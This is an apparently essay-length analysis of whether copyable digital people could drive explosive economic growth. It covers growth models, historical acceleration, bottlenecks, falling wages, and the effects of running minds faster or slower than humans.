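| Share of fixed factors, g | b × g if b = 2.5 | Years to infinity | b × g if b = 3.4 | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 42 | 0.34 | 58 |
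| 0.2 | 0.50 | 64 | 0.68 | About 120 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | About 130 | 1.02 | Never; growth slows |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | Never; growth becomes constant | 1.36 | Never; growth slows |

The exact dates mean little because they depend on invented starting numbers. The more useful result is that growth accelerates if fixed factors, such as land, have a share below about 0.3 to 0.4. If new ideas get harder to find but there are no fixed factors, growth still accelerates, and the model reaches infinity in 31 to 38 years instead of 14. Scarce land and harder-to-find ideas together can prevent acceleration, because the economy then needs better technology to support each larger population, and that technology keeps getting harder to produce.

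A lower k would not easily reverse this result, because the estimate of b depends on k. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with k at 0.75 and found that research productivity fell by 4.1 percent a year instead of 5.3. That implies a b of about 2.7, so the threshold for g, which is k/b, stays just under 0.3. But the threshold would fall substantially if copies duplicated each other's work more than human researchers do, because past data would then overstate k for copies.

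The true value of b could also be lower than these estimates. Bloom and colleagues mention that firms may be doing more research just to protect their market position, and that cuts to basic research may have made later research less productive. Either would make ideas look harder to find than they are. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes that falling research productivity means ideas are getting harder to find. For chips, Bloom and colleagues put b at just 0.2, because chip density improved so quickly compared with the decline in research productivity. Progress in chips would directly lower the cost of copying a digital person, so the figure for the whole economy may be too high for that part of the loop.

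Nobody knows how large g, the share of fixed factors, would be in an economy of digital people. Digital people wouldn't need farmland, but their computers would need sites, energy and metals. The equations also keep g constant, but that share could rise as the population grew.

### Whether growth has accelerated before

If the loop once made growth accelerate, that would be evidence that harder ideas and scarce land need not stop it. Roodman studied estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, from an estimated 4 million people living on $400 each, and ends at about $74 trillion. Constant percentage growth fits it badly, but a power law fits very well:

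Y = C/(T − t)^m

Here Y is output, t is the year, T is the year the curve reaches infinity, and C and m are constants. Output grows by the same factor each time the remaining time before T halves. Roodman built a version with random shocks to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Its median date for infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. He had hoped randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but it remained almost certain.

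Roodman also tested whether the model, fitted only to earlier data, could predict each later point. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the histories simulated from 1700. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, but it has been surprisingly low since 1990. These misses suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past and that the smooth curve describes recent decades poorly.

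Critics think there was no long acceleration to explain. Davidson reports that most studies of very long-run growth emphasise one big change around the Industrial Revolution. The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggests that this change could have been slow, which would explain the rise in growth between 1500 and 1900 without a feedback loop running for 10,000 years. He also doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before the Industrial Revolution.

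It is hard to tell from the available data whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few sudden jumps. Most people lived close to subsistence before about 1800, so the early output figures are largely rough population estimates multiplied by a constant income per person. The first two points in the series are also 5,000 years apart.

The economist Michael Kremer found some independent evidence for the loop. Davidson reports that Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from each other for thousands of years. The regions with more people in 10,000 BCE had better technology in 1500, and the two rankings matched perfectly, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But Eurasia, for example, may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking even if population didn't affect ideas.

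Davidson concludes that the loop probably played an important part in long-run growth but does not fully explain it. This seems fair, though it gives limited guidance about digital people. In a farming society where land had a share of one third, a b of 3.4 and a k of 1 would make b × g about 1.1, too high for growth to accelerate. If growth did accelerate in such a society, ideas must have been easier to find then, or something else must have caused the acceleration. If growth did not accelerate there, it still could in an economy that needs little land.

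### Hanson's estimate of monthly doubling

Robin Hanson forecasts faster growth from brain emulations than anything in Davidson's report, and he relies on a different reading of history. Hanson (2000) modelled very long-run growth as a series of "growth modes", in which the economy grows at a steady rate for a long time and then jumps to a much faster steady rate. He wanted to estimate the chance of another such jump, originally to see whether it could justify high stock prices.

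Economic growth has sped up sharply twice since humans lived by foraging, once with farming and once with industry. Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2008), calculates that a third jump like these would make the economy grow 60 to 250 times faster. He says the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, would then double in a week to a month. Those doubling times are a little too short, because dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

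The estimate of how fast the change would happen also comes from these precedents. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, growth would reach one doubling a year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal. Within two more years, the economy might be a million times larger. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson expects the jump sometime in the next century if the pattern continues, and thinks there is a decent chance that machines as smart as humans, perhaps emulations, will cause it.

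Hanson bases his monthly figure on two past jumps in growth, not on the price of computers or the cost of copying a mind, and he proposes emulations as a plausible cause of a third jump. Two jumps are thin evidence for a particular doubling time, but his argument doesn't depend on Roodman's smooth acceleration, so someone who thinks history moved in steps could reject the power law and still expect another step.

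For the whole economy to double in a month, as forecast, factories and power stations would also have to double that quickly. In the reader comments on Econlib (2016), one person thought it reasonable that hardware, electricity and building space could double in a month. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky understood the economist Bryan Caplan to deny that an emulation economy could double even in a year, and replied that molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, would make it possible. Such machinery might remove the obstacle, but the forecast would then depend on a second undeveloped technology as well as on copied minds.

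### Davidson's odds

Davidson uses a less extreme threshold, defining explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a shorter account for general readers, Davidson (2021) explains that the economy would then double every two or three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years since 1900. Karnofsky prompted the investigation, so it isn't an entirely independent check on Karnofsky's argument, although several outside economists commented on it.

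In the main scenario, AI robots can do any human job for less than a human costs. Firms could use their income to build more of these robots, so investment would again increase the supply of labour, restoring the feedback loop. Davidson found that many different growth models lead to explosive growth under this assumption, including ones economists designed to explain steady growth.

He also found it surprisingly hard to explain why growth should stay steady. In most models that explain technological progress, growth is constant only if some parameter has one exact value, and it speeds up or slows down if the value is even slightly different. In the condition above, for example, growth is constant only when k equals b × g exactly. Davidson thinks recent steady growth most likely came from a growing human population, which supplied more researchers as ideas became harder to find. The United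 Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so he thinks that without advanced AI, economic growth is more likely to slow gradually than to continue at today's rate for another century.

Most economists would probably give explosive growth much lower odds. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert saw a 90 percent chance that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. However, the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't ask about advanced AI, so they may not have considered that output could be used to create more workers.

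Davidson gives more than a 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century, and more than a one-in-three chance that it will cause such growth if it does. Multiplying these gives his overall estimate of more than 10 percent. The estimate of when AI will arrive has little to do with copied minds, but the estimate of its effect on growth might apply to them, because he mentions brain emulation in a footnote as another technology that could make population accumulable.

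That would work only if running a copy became far cheaper than it would be on today's chips. If it did, Davidson's estimate of one in three would be a reasonable first guess for digital people too. His estimate already accounts for the chance that something would hold growth below 30 percent, which he puts at less than half, though he says he has spent very little time on the question.

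## What would limit growth from copying

Even if copies were cheap, several things could hold growth below 30 percent a year. Copies might be unable to do some essential work, or they might all have the same ideas. The economy could run short of energy and land, and governments could forbid copying. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine such objections to growth forecasts for AI that can replace human workers. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, supported their work. Most of the objections apply equally to digital people.

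### Work that copies cannot do

Economists who doubt explosive growth usually argue that the slowest part of an economy holds back the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to this idea. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) takes it from the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand. In the paper's account, growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

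Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write this as a production function with "weak links":

Y = (Σ aᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and aᵢ is the task's weight. The weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one cannot replace another.

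When σ is one half, the formula becomes 1/Y = Σ aᵢ/Yᵢ. Suppose every Yᵢ starts at 1, so output is also 1. If digital people can then do unlimited amounts of 90 percent of tasks, the terms for those tasks drop to zero. That leaves 1/Y = 0.1, so output rises tenfold to 10 and stays there until someone improves the other 10 percent of tasks. At an insurance firm, for example, Ruth's copies might answer every email at once, but the firm could still settle only as many flood claims as its inspectors had time to check in person.

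The tenfold figure assumes that the people and machines that did the other 90 percent of tasks now do nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then gets ten times as many workers and machines, and output rises 100-fold. The table applies both versions of the formula to several cases, including one with the lower σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

| Share of tasks copies cannot do | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, workers and machines move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers and machines move |
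|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A tenfold rise over nine years would mean growth of about 30 percent a year, which is explosive by Davidson's definition. The same rise over 50 years would mean less than 5 percent a year. Weak links therefore ensure that a boom would end, but one could still happen if copies can take over most tasks quickly.

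The objection is much stronger if copies can do only desk work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that tasks a remote worker could do make up about a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, making all of them free would produce a one-time rise in output of less than a fifth. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) estimates that AI could in practice take over about 48 percent of tasks, after allowing for legal liability and the cost of checking AI's work and fitting it into firms. Even with σ at one half, making those tasks free would not quite double output if no workers moved to other tasks. Explosive growth therefore depends on robots as well as copied minds.

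Karnofsky replies in a footnote to his 2021 essay. He divides the work of making more computers into raw materials, design, manufacturing and energy. Digital people could design chips virtually, direct robots in mines and factories, and develop cheaper solar panels for the robots to build. Eventually they could send robots to space to build solar panels and computer factories there.

This reply changes which tasks count as essential. Jones and Tonetti mention several jobs that people will probably keep for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten. Such jobs might limit living standards for biological humans, but making chips doesn't depend on them. The population of digital people could therefore grow explosively while the economy that humans experience grew much more slowly. But Karnofsky claims only that robots could "in principle"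 do all the mining and manufacturing, and a single step in chip-making that still needed human hands would limit how fast chips could be made. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour would persist in this way under unlimited computing power only if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any finite cost. If computing power is limited, a high enough cost can be sufficient.

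The incentives to bring that cost down would be strong, because the remaining tasks become more valuable as the others get cheaper. In the worked case, reducing the remaining share from 10 percent to 9 raises output by 11 percent, while going from 2 percent to 1 doubles it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) similarly concludes that when automation learns from data and tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that slow automation would prevent explosive growth at 10 to 33 percent.

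History suggests that these last steps can take a long time. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that electrification, cars and the internet never lifted long-run growth in American incomes above its usual 2 percent a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. He thinks growth could accelerate, but only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

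Jones and Tonetti simulate how long that might take. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. In either case, if 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. The results are preliminary, and they call one input "heroic" because it came from asking ChatGPT which tasks had become automated and when.

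Their model also assumes that labour improves slowly and grows with the human population, whereas firms could manufacture digital people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, humans must still check it, and this last 1 percent limits growth. But a digital auditor could check accounts as well as the human she was copied from, so checking would limit growth only if the law or customers insisted on a biological auditor.

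In other recent work on AI, the outcome also depends on how fast the remaining share shrinks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that growth could still run to infinity despite bottlenecks if automation advanced fast enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI research slows if the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly.

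### A thousand copies with the same idea

If a firm makes a thousand copies of a brilliant researcher, they may all have the same ideas. Suppose a chemist has a 1 percent chance of solving a certain problem this year. Among a thousand equally good chemists who think independently, at least one would almost certainly solve it. A thousand copies who started with the same memories and followed the same train of thought would still have only a 1 percent chance between them. Real copies would do better as their thinking diverged, but probably worse than a thousand independent chemists.

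Human researchers duplicate each other's work too. Drawing on two reviews of the evidence, Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of 0.2 for k, the return to more researchers in the growth condition. At that value, a thousand researchers make only about four times as much progress as one. But the same reviews suggest that b is also 0.2, which means ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimated. Acceleration depends on the ratio of k to b, so these figures are more favourable to it than Bloom's, although growth would build up more slowly.

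The objection would be decisive if copies had a much lower k than human researchers and ideas got harder to find at the same rate. In an economy where land and other fixed factors have a share of 0.2, and b is 2.5, the lower of Bloom's estimates for the whole economy, growth accelerates only if a thousand copies make at least 32 times as much progress as one. If b is 0.2 in the same economy, they need to make only 1.3 times as much. Nobody can measure this before digital people exist, and the evidence on human researchers doesn't settle it.

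Employers could reduce the duplication by training copies in different fields. One copy of the chemist could spend five years learning biology while another studied materials. Training each specialist would be slow, but the firm could then copy her as often as it liked. Karnofsky suggests that someone might make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful one and copy her. Firms could also start with scans of several people, since the argument doesn't depend on copying only one.

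Much research also consists of doing work that somebody has already thought of. A thousand copies who agree on the best experiments can still divide them up, though each experiment may take as long as it did before. Blind spots are harder to remove, because a copy who reviews the chemist's results may overlook the same kinds of error that she does. The copies' similarity would therefore probably slow growth, especially in fields that depend on rare insights, but it would stop the acceleration only if training them separately did little to make them think differently.

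### Energy, land and hardware

Physical resources could limit both how large an economy can get and how fast it can grow, and people often confuse these limits when they argue about resources. An economy could grow explosively for years before reaching its maximum size, or grow slowly while still far below it.

Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate how large the economy could get. The Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use. About 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, so the built-up area could grow about 67-fold. If the economy needed land and energy in proportion to output, it could grow at 30 percent a year for 16 years before land ran out. At Hanson's pace of one doubling a month, land would run out in about six months, and each doubling of efficiency would add only one more month.

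Karnofsky's answer is to expand into space, where energy and raw materials are abundant. That would raise the maximum enormously, but it would not sustain steady percentage growth forever. Even if settlers spread in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they had reached would grow with the cube of time, so its percentage growth rate would keep falling.

How fast the economy can grow depends partly on the cost of building another worker. Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple model in which technology stays the same and firms invest in both digital workers and ordinary machines. With the numbers they take from the American economy, the long-run growth rate is approximately:

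growth per year = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

Here s is the share of output that the economy invests, and c is the cost in dollars of building one digital worker. If s is 20 percent, growth reaches 30 percent a year when c is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu think that price is plausible for AI as efficient as a human brain. They use Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second and leave out the cost of robots. By the same formula, c would have to be about $130 for the economy to double every month.

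Brain emulations would be far more expensive at first. Erdil and Besiroglu price an H100 chip at around $30,000, so the 20,000 chips assumed earlier for one emulation would cost $600 million, or 40,000 times the price needed for growth of 30 percent. They cite an estimate that the cost of computing halves every two and a half years. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 38 years, unless someone found a cheaper way to run the same mind.

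Factories and power stations also take time to build. China has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu put its fastest growth at about 15 percent. They argue that 30 percent, only twice as fast, isn't out of reach if AI helps build the factories. They put the chance that scarce land, energy or capital would prevent explosive growth at 10 to 33 percent. Their argument about 30 percent is reasonable, but it doesn't support Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling, which would multiply the economy by about 4,000 in a year. Physical limits are therefore a much stronger objection to his forecast than to Davidson's 30 percent threshold.

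### Who may copy whom, and who buys the output

A ban on copying would stop the growth loop, but a rule that only required consent might have little effect, because copies of a single skilled person who agreed to unlimited copying could fill millions of jobs.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be only partly successful, like nuclear arms control, because AI would offer both wealth and military power. They cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took both out of the country anyway, and Parliament had abandoned the policy by the 1840s. Early digital people would be easier to control because they would need tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Control would get harder as computing got cheaper, and a ban would have to cover every country able to run copies. Erdil and Besiroglu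 again put the chance of regulation preventing explosive growth at 10 to 33 percent.

People also have to want what the copies produce. They may prefer human teachers and therapists, just as they still watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which customers insist on humans for a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third. Output still rises eightfold if workers can move to those tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that a preference for humans would prevent explosive growth at only 1 to 10 percent.

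Ownership affects demand too. If digital people can earn and spend money, every copy is also a customer, at least for computing time, and total output can grow simply because there are more of them. If they are property, or official statistics ignore what they consume, growth has to appear as more goods for a fairly constant number of humans or as more investment. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that this is harder without new technology, but point out that in most countries output would multiply many times over if everyone had the living standards of the country's richest people. Owners could also spend their profits on more computers, which is the demand the growth loop needs.

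Taking all nine objections together, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They give five of the objections a 10 to 33 percent chance each of preventing it, and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance each. If the objections were independent, the midpoints of those ranges would leave only about a one-in-four chance of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true chance is higher because several objections depend on the same unknowns, such as σ, and because workers clever enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. This argument is sensible, but nobody knows how closely related the objections are, so the overall figure is mostly a matter of judgement.

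### Why wages could fall while output soars

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers who would benefit from the growth. He argues that people could make digital minds much faster than the economy could grow, so wages would quickly fall to subsistence if regulation allowed it. For a digital person, subsistence is the cost of the computing and energy needed to run her.

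Suppose Ruth earns $100,000 a year and running a copy of her costs $10,000. An employer can make another copy, pay her slightly less than Ruth and keep the difference. Other employers will do the same as long as a copy's work is worth more than $10,000. If land and machines stay fixed and labour's share of output is 70 percent, pay falls by a factor of ten once there are about 2,150 times as many workers. Output per worker is then a tenth of what it was, but total output and the income of those who own the land and machines are both 215 times as large.

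Pay falls here because Hanson assumes that copies increase faster than everything else, at least for a while. If land, machines and customers multiplied as quickly, each new worker would be as productive as the last. The first worked example of the growth loop left out scarce inputs, so its output per person kept rising. Better technology would not necessarily help the workers, since employers could respond to each improvement by making more copies until pay fell again.

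The argument also requires someone competent to accept very low pay, or to have no choice. With free copying, one such person could be enough. If a clerk enjoys the work and asks only for her running costs, her copies could take every job like hers, including Ruth's, even if the other clerks object. A company with exclusive rights to copy the best clerks might instead limit the number of copies and charge high fees for them, though it might not share the money with the clerks.

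Biological humans would face the same competition, and $10,000 a year might not cover their food and rent. Those with land or shares could live on the returns, but those with only their labour to sell could not, unless they did work that copies cannot do. In the weak-link example, nearly all the income would go to people doing the last 10 percent of tasks once the others were free, so electricians and nurses might become rich, at least until displaced clerks retrained or robots improved.

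None of this could happen if running a digital person cost $40,000 an hour, as estimated for an early emulation. If the cost fell to a few dollars an hour, Ruth's pay would depend on the law, which could limit copying or guarantee digital people more than their running costs. Hanson thinks that without such laws, digital people could suffer poverty, disease and war as easily as people did several centuries ago. A reader of his post objected that disease, at least, should be easy to prevent in a virtual world. Poverty is harder to prevent, because digital people have to pay for computing time to keep running.

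## Running faster or slower than biological humans

A digital person who pays for her own computing time can choose to run faster or slower than a biological human. Running faster lets her finish a thought sooner but doesn't make the thought any better. At 1,000 times human speed, Ruth gets through insurance claims sooner but makes the same mistakes as before.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes speed from two other ways to surpass a human mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. Speed can partly make up for a lack of quality, because a fast mind has more time to study. If Ruth ran a thousand times faster than a biological human, she could complete a five-year degree in under two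 days.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed. The emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a human friend drops a teacup, the emulation watches it fall for several hours. Several hours is slightly too long, since a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter at that speed.

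### What speed costs

If the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, the hardware that runs a million minds at human speed could instead run a thousand minds at a thousand times human speed. Either way, the owner gets a million subjective years of thought per calendar year.

Hanson expects cost to be roughly proportional because a brain consists of billions of slow parts working at the same time. A processor that simulates many neurons has to deal with them in turn. Giving each processor half as many neurons doubles the speed and requires twice as many processors, so a subjective hour costs the same. In *Scales*, the sixth chapter of *The Age of Em*, he calls the highest speed at which this still holds the "top cheap" speed, and estimates it in two ways:

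- Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light. In a computer the size of a brain, signals would therefore arrive at least a million times sooner.
- A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to simulate one firing, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

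The second estimate depends on Hanson's figure of 10,000 cycles, which he gives as an example, not a measurement. Both estimates assume that energy and cooling are cheap.

Energy could make speed more expensive. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expects that from about 2035, computers will be able to save more energy per operation only by using "reversible" designs, which rarely erase information. In such designs, the energy used per operation rises with the speed of each circuit. If a circuit runs at speed v, costs r to rent and has an energy cost set by e, then:

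cost per operation = r/v + ev

The cost per thought is lowest at the speed where the two terms are equal. Doubling that speed makes each thought cost 25 percent more, and running ten times as fast makes it cost about five times as much. Short bursts of speed would therefore be affordable, but someone who wanted to stay fast would do better to rent more circuits and run each at its cheapest speed.

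Today's hardware is far below the top cheap speed. The largest brain simulation so far ran at only about 1/120 of biological speed. If one emulation needs 20,000 chips to run at human speed, and cost rises in proportion to speed, running it a thousand times faster would take 20 million chips, or half the world's expected stock. Those chips would also have to be close together. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across a 15-centimetre brain in just over a millisecond. An emulation running a thousand times faster would have about a microsecond, in which an electronic signal travels roughly 190 metres. The 20 million chips would make up 200 clusters the size of xAI's Colossus, which could not fit into that space. Large speed-ups therefore require much smaller and more efficient hardware.

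### When speed is worth more than numbers

An employer with a fixed budget could run a thousand programmers at human speed or one at a thousand times that speed. *Superintelligence 5* gives several reasons to prefer the fast one. A group can share a task only if the task divides into parts, and the group's members lose time communicating. They also can't finish each part any sooner. Someone running at ten times human speed can look up a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once are only a little quicker than one.

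Suppose a program takes 50 years to write at human speed because each part depends on the one before. A programmer running a thousand times faster would finish it in 18 days, while a thousand programmers at human speed would still take 50 years. Hanson therefore expects programmers and managers to be among the fastest workers, with each manager supervising more people than managers do today.

Many minds are better than one fast mind when a problem needs different kinds of knowledge or independent attempts. A fast mind also ages sooner. Hanson thinks that within a few subjective centuries, digital people would become too inflexible to compete. At a thousand times human speed, 300 subjective years pass in less than four months.

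Much work also has to wait for the physical world. Suppose a project takes a year at human speed, and f is the share of that year spent waiting for things nobody can hurry. If the workers think s times faster, the project takes f + (1 − f)/s years, so:

overall gain = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much adding processors speeds up a program. If f is 0.1 and s is 1,000, the project finishes about 10 times sooner. Raising s to a million barely helps, because the tenth of a year spent waiting remains. A neuroscientist running at 1,000 times human speed would wait more than 80 subjective years for cells that need a month to mature, though she could pause herself and spend almost nothing on computing in the meantime.

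Fast researchers could reduce f by running more experiments at once or by thinking longer about which ones to run. They could also use smaller robots. Hanson suggests that a mind running at a thousand times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall, because its limbs could move fast enough to keep up. Such robots might help with assembling electronics, but they would not shorten a ten-year trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

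The formula can also be used to compare speeding up one researcher with adding more researchers. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.2 for the return to more researchers, a thousand researchers make only about four times as much progress as one. A single researcher running a thousand times faster makes more progress than all of them if waiting takes up less than a quarter of her project. With a return of 0.75, the thousand make 178 times as much progress as one, and she does better only if waiting takes up less than about half a percent. This comparison somewhat favours her, since returns may be low partly because good ideas run out, which would slow her down too.

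Karnofsky thinks speed would add to the economic effects of copying, while Hanson says in his book that speed alone should not increase growth much. If cost is proportional to speed, Hanson is probably closer to the truth, because the same money then buys the same total amount of thought at any speed, and factories still take calendar time to build. Speed would add most to growth where progress depends on a long chain of ideas that one person has to work out in order, as in some mathematics and software.

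### Distance

A faster person notices shorter delays. If she can tolerate a felt delay of t seconds, and signals travel to her partner and back at the speed of light, c, the greatest possible distance between them is:

d = ct/(2s)

The next table uses a delay of 0.1 seconds, about the shortest that a person would notice in conversation.

| Speed-up | Subjective length of a calendar week | Subjective length of a four-year term | Farthest partner |
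|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 4 years | 15,000 km |
| 10 | 10 weeks | 40 years | 1,500 km |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 4,000 years | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 19,000 years | 4 million years | 15 m |

At a thousandfold speed, Ruth can talk naturally to anyone in the same city, but if she is in London, she waits at least 37 subjective seconds for a reply from New York. At a millionfold, her whole social circle has to be in the same room. These delays are a reason to expect moderate speeds even if higher ones cost no more per thought. Hanson expects a typical working speed of about a thousandfold and very large cities, because people whose minds run near each other can meet without travelling.

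Running faster also makes space settlement less attractive. A seven-month flight to Mars would feel like nearly 600 years to a digital person running a thousand times faster than a human, and Hanson thinks delays like this would strongly discourage space travel. The travellers could pause themselves for the journey, but investors who kept running at home would wait what felt like centuries for any return. Karnofsky's prediction that digital people would spread through the galaxy therefore depends on some of them being very patient or running slowly.

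### Uneven speeds

Digital people on the same project could run at different speeds. Suppose three parts of a computer system take 2, 5 and 10 subjective years to build, and the customer wants all of them in ten days. The engineers building them could run at 73, 183 and 365 times normal human speed and finish together. If one fell behind, the firm could speed her up. Karnofsky, who takes the idea from *The Age of Em*, thinks this would make it possible to carry out complicated plans that would otherwise fail if one step was late. If running costs are proportional to speed, the firm pays for 17 subjective years whatever speeds it chooses.

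Speed could also vary during the day. If Ruth answered clients at human speed and ran a thousand times faster for her 16 hours of sleep and leisure, she would be away from her desk for 58 seconds. People at different speeds could still meet if the slower person temporarily moved to faster hardware. Because such moves are inconvenient, Hanson expects most people to settle at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it.

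Someone who no longer wants to work could live very slowly. Suppose again that running Ruth at human speed costs $10,000 a year. If cost is proportional to speed, running her at a thousandth of that speed would cost $10 a year. Fifty more subjective years would still cost $500,000 in total, but spread over 50,000 calendar years, so the interest on $500 of savings at 2 percent a year would pay for them.

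But her savings and server would have to last that long. Hanson points out that a slow retiree's lifespan depends on how long the civilisation around her remains stable. If it collapsed after a century, Ruth would have experienced about five more weeks.

Running a digital person more slowly saves processor time but not storage, because the computer still has to keep all her memories. Once storage accounts for most of the cost, slowing her down further saves little money. In AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson estimates that storage reaches this point between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, a digital retiree would experience about a third of a second per century. AI Impacts comments that "immortality looks a lot like dying" at these rates.

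A retiree who chose a less extreme speed might hardly notice the slowdown. In Karnofsky's sketch, a temporary copy retires and lives among other slow people, including retired copies of her friends and relatives. He compares the change to moving house, since she might need a new job and some new friends.

### Living beside much faster people

Digital politics could also move quickly. A reader commenting on Econlib suggested that emulations would conduct their politics at a thousand times human speed if that was affordable. Biological humans could still follow the outline of events, much as people now read history books, with each daily bulletin covering nearly three subjective years. They would have more difficulty responding in time. If a human took a week to read a proposed law and write an objection, it would arrive 19 subjective years later, when the digital legislators might have already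 replaced the law several times.

Digital people could agree to slow down to negotiate with humans, but the sides would still not be equal. During a ten-minute break, a digital team that returned to a thousand times human speed could spend a subjective week preparing its next offer. Even if the digital negotiators stayed at human speed throughout, their advisers might run faster. Long agreements would also be difficult. A ten-year treaty would last 10,000 subjective years for the digital side, and the digital people who signed it would probably retire within months of human time.

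Employing fast workers is easier because the employer can pay for results. A human manager could assign a report in the evening and receive more than a year's work the next morning. She couldn't supervise the work as it happened, so she would need a good way to check the finished report. Many digital employees would have no reason to run so fast. For example, human speed suits a job that involves talking to human clients.

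Some humans would keep up by becoming digital. Karnofsky imagines firms offering jobs only to people who make this change, because employees have to work at the same speed as their colleagues. Others might follow because their friends and families had done so. People would therefore be under pressure to accept an irreversible procedure, since the first scans would destroy the brain. Those who refused would lose influence.

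Hanson expects people who remain biological to live comfortably on the margins. In *The Age of Em*, he compares them to retirees. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because workers have personal ties to them. He admits that digital people wouldn't expect to become human the way workers expect to retire, but says digital retirees, who run slowly, would be vulnerable in similar ways.

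This gives digital people an interest in protecting property, but that interest would have to last a long time. Hanson thinks the era of emulations might be over in a year or two. Digital people running a thousand times faster than humans would experience that as one or two thousand years, longer than almost any legal system has survived. The interest would also protect humans only if digital people continued to see an attack on human property as a threat to their own retirees. They might instead write a law that protects only digital retirees.

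### A motive to stop things changing

Humans who can't keep up with events may try to prevent some of them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes this argument about AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that faster thinking would speed up technological progress and social processes, which are the main causes of wars and shifts in power. A biological human could then live through a lot of turmoil in a single year. Leaders who wanted only to stay safe and in power for their own lifetimes might therefore have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be. The argument requires only that minds think quickly, so it also applies to digital people.

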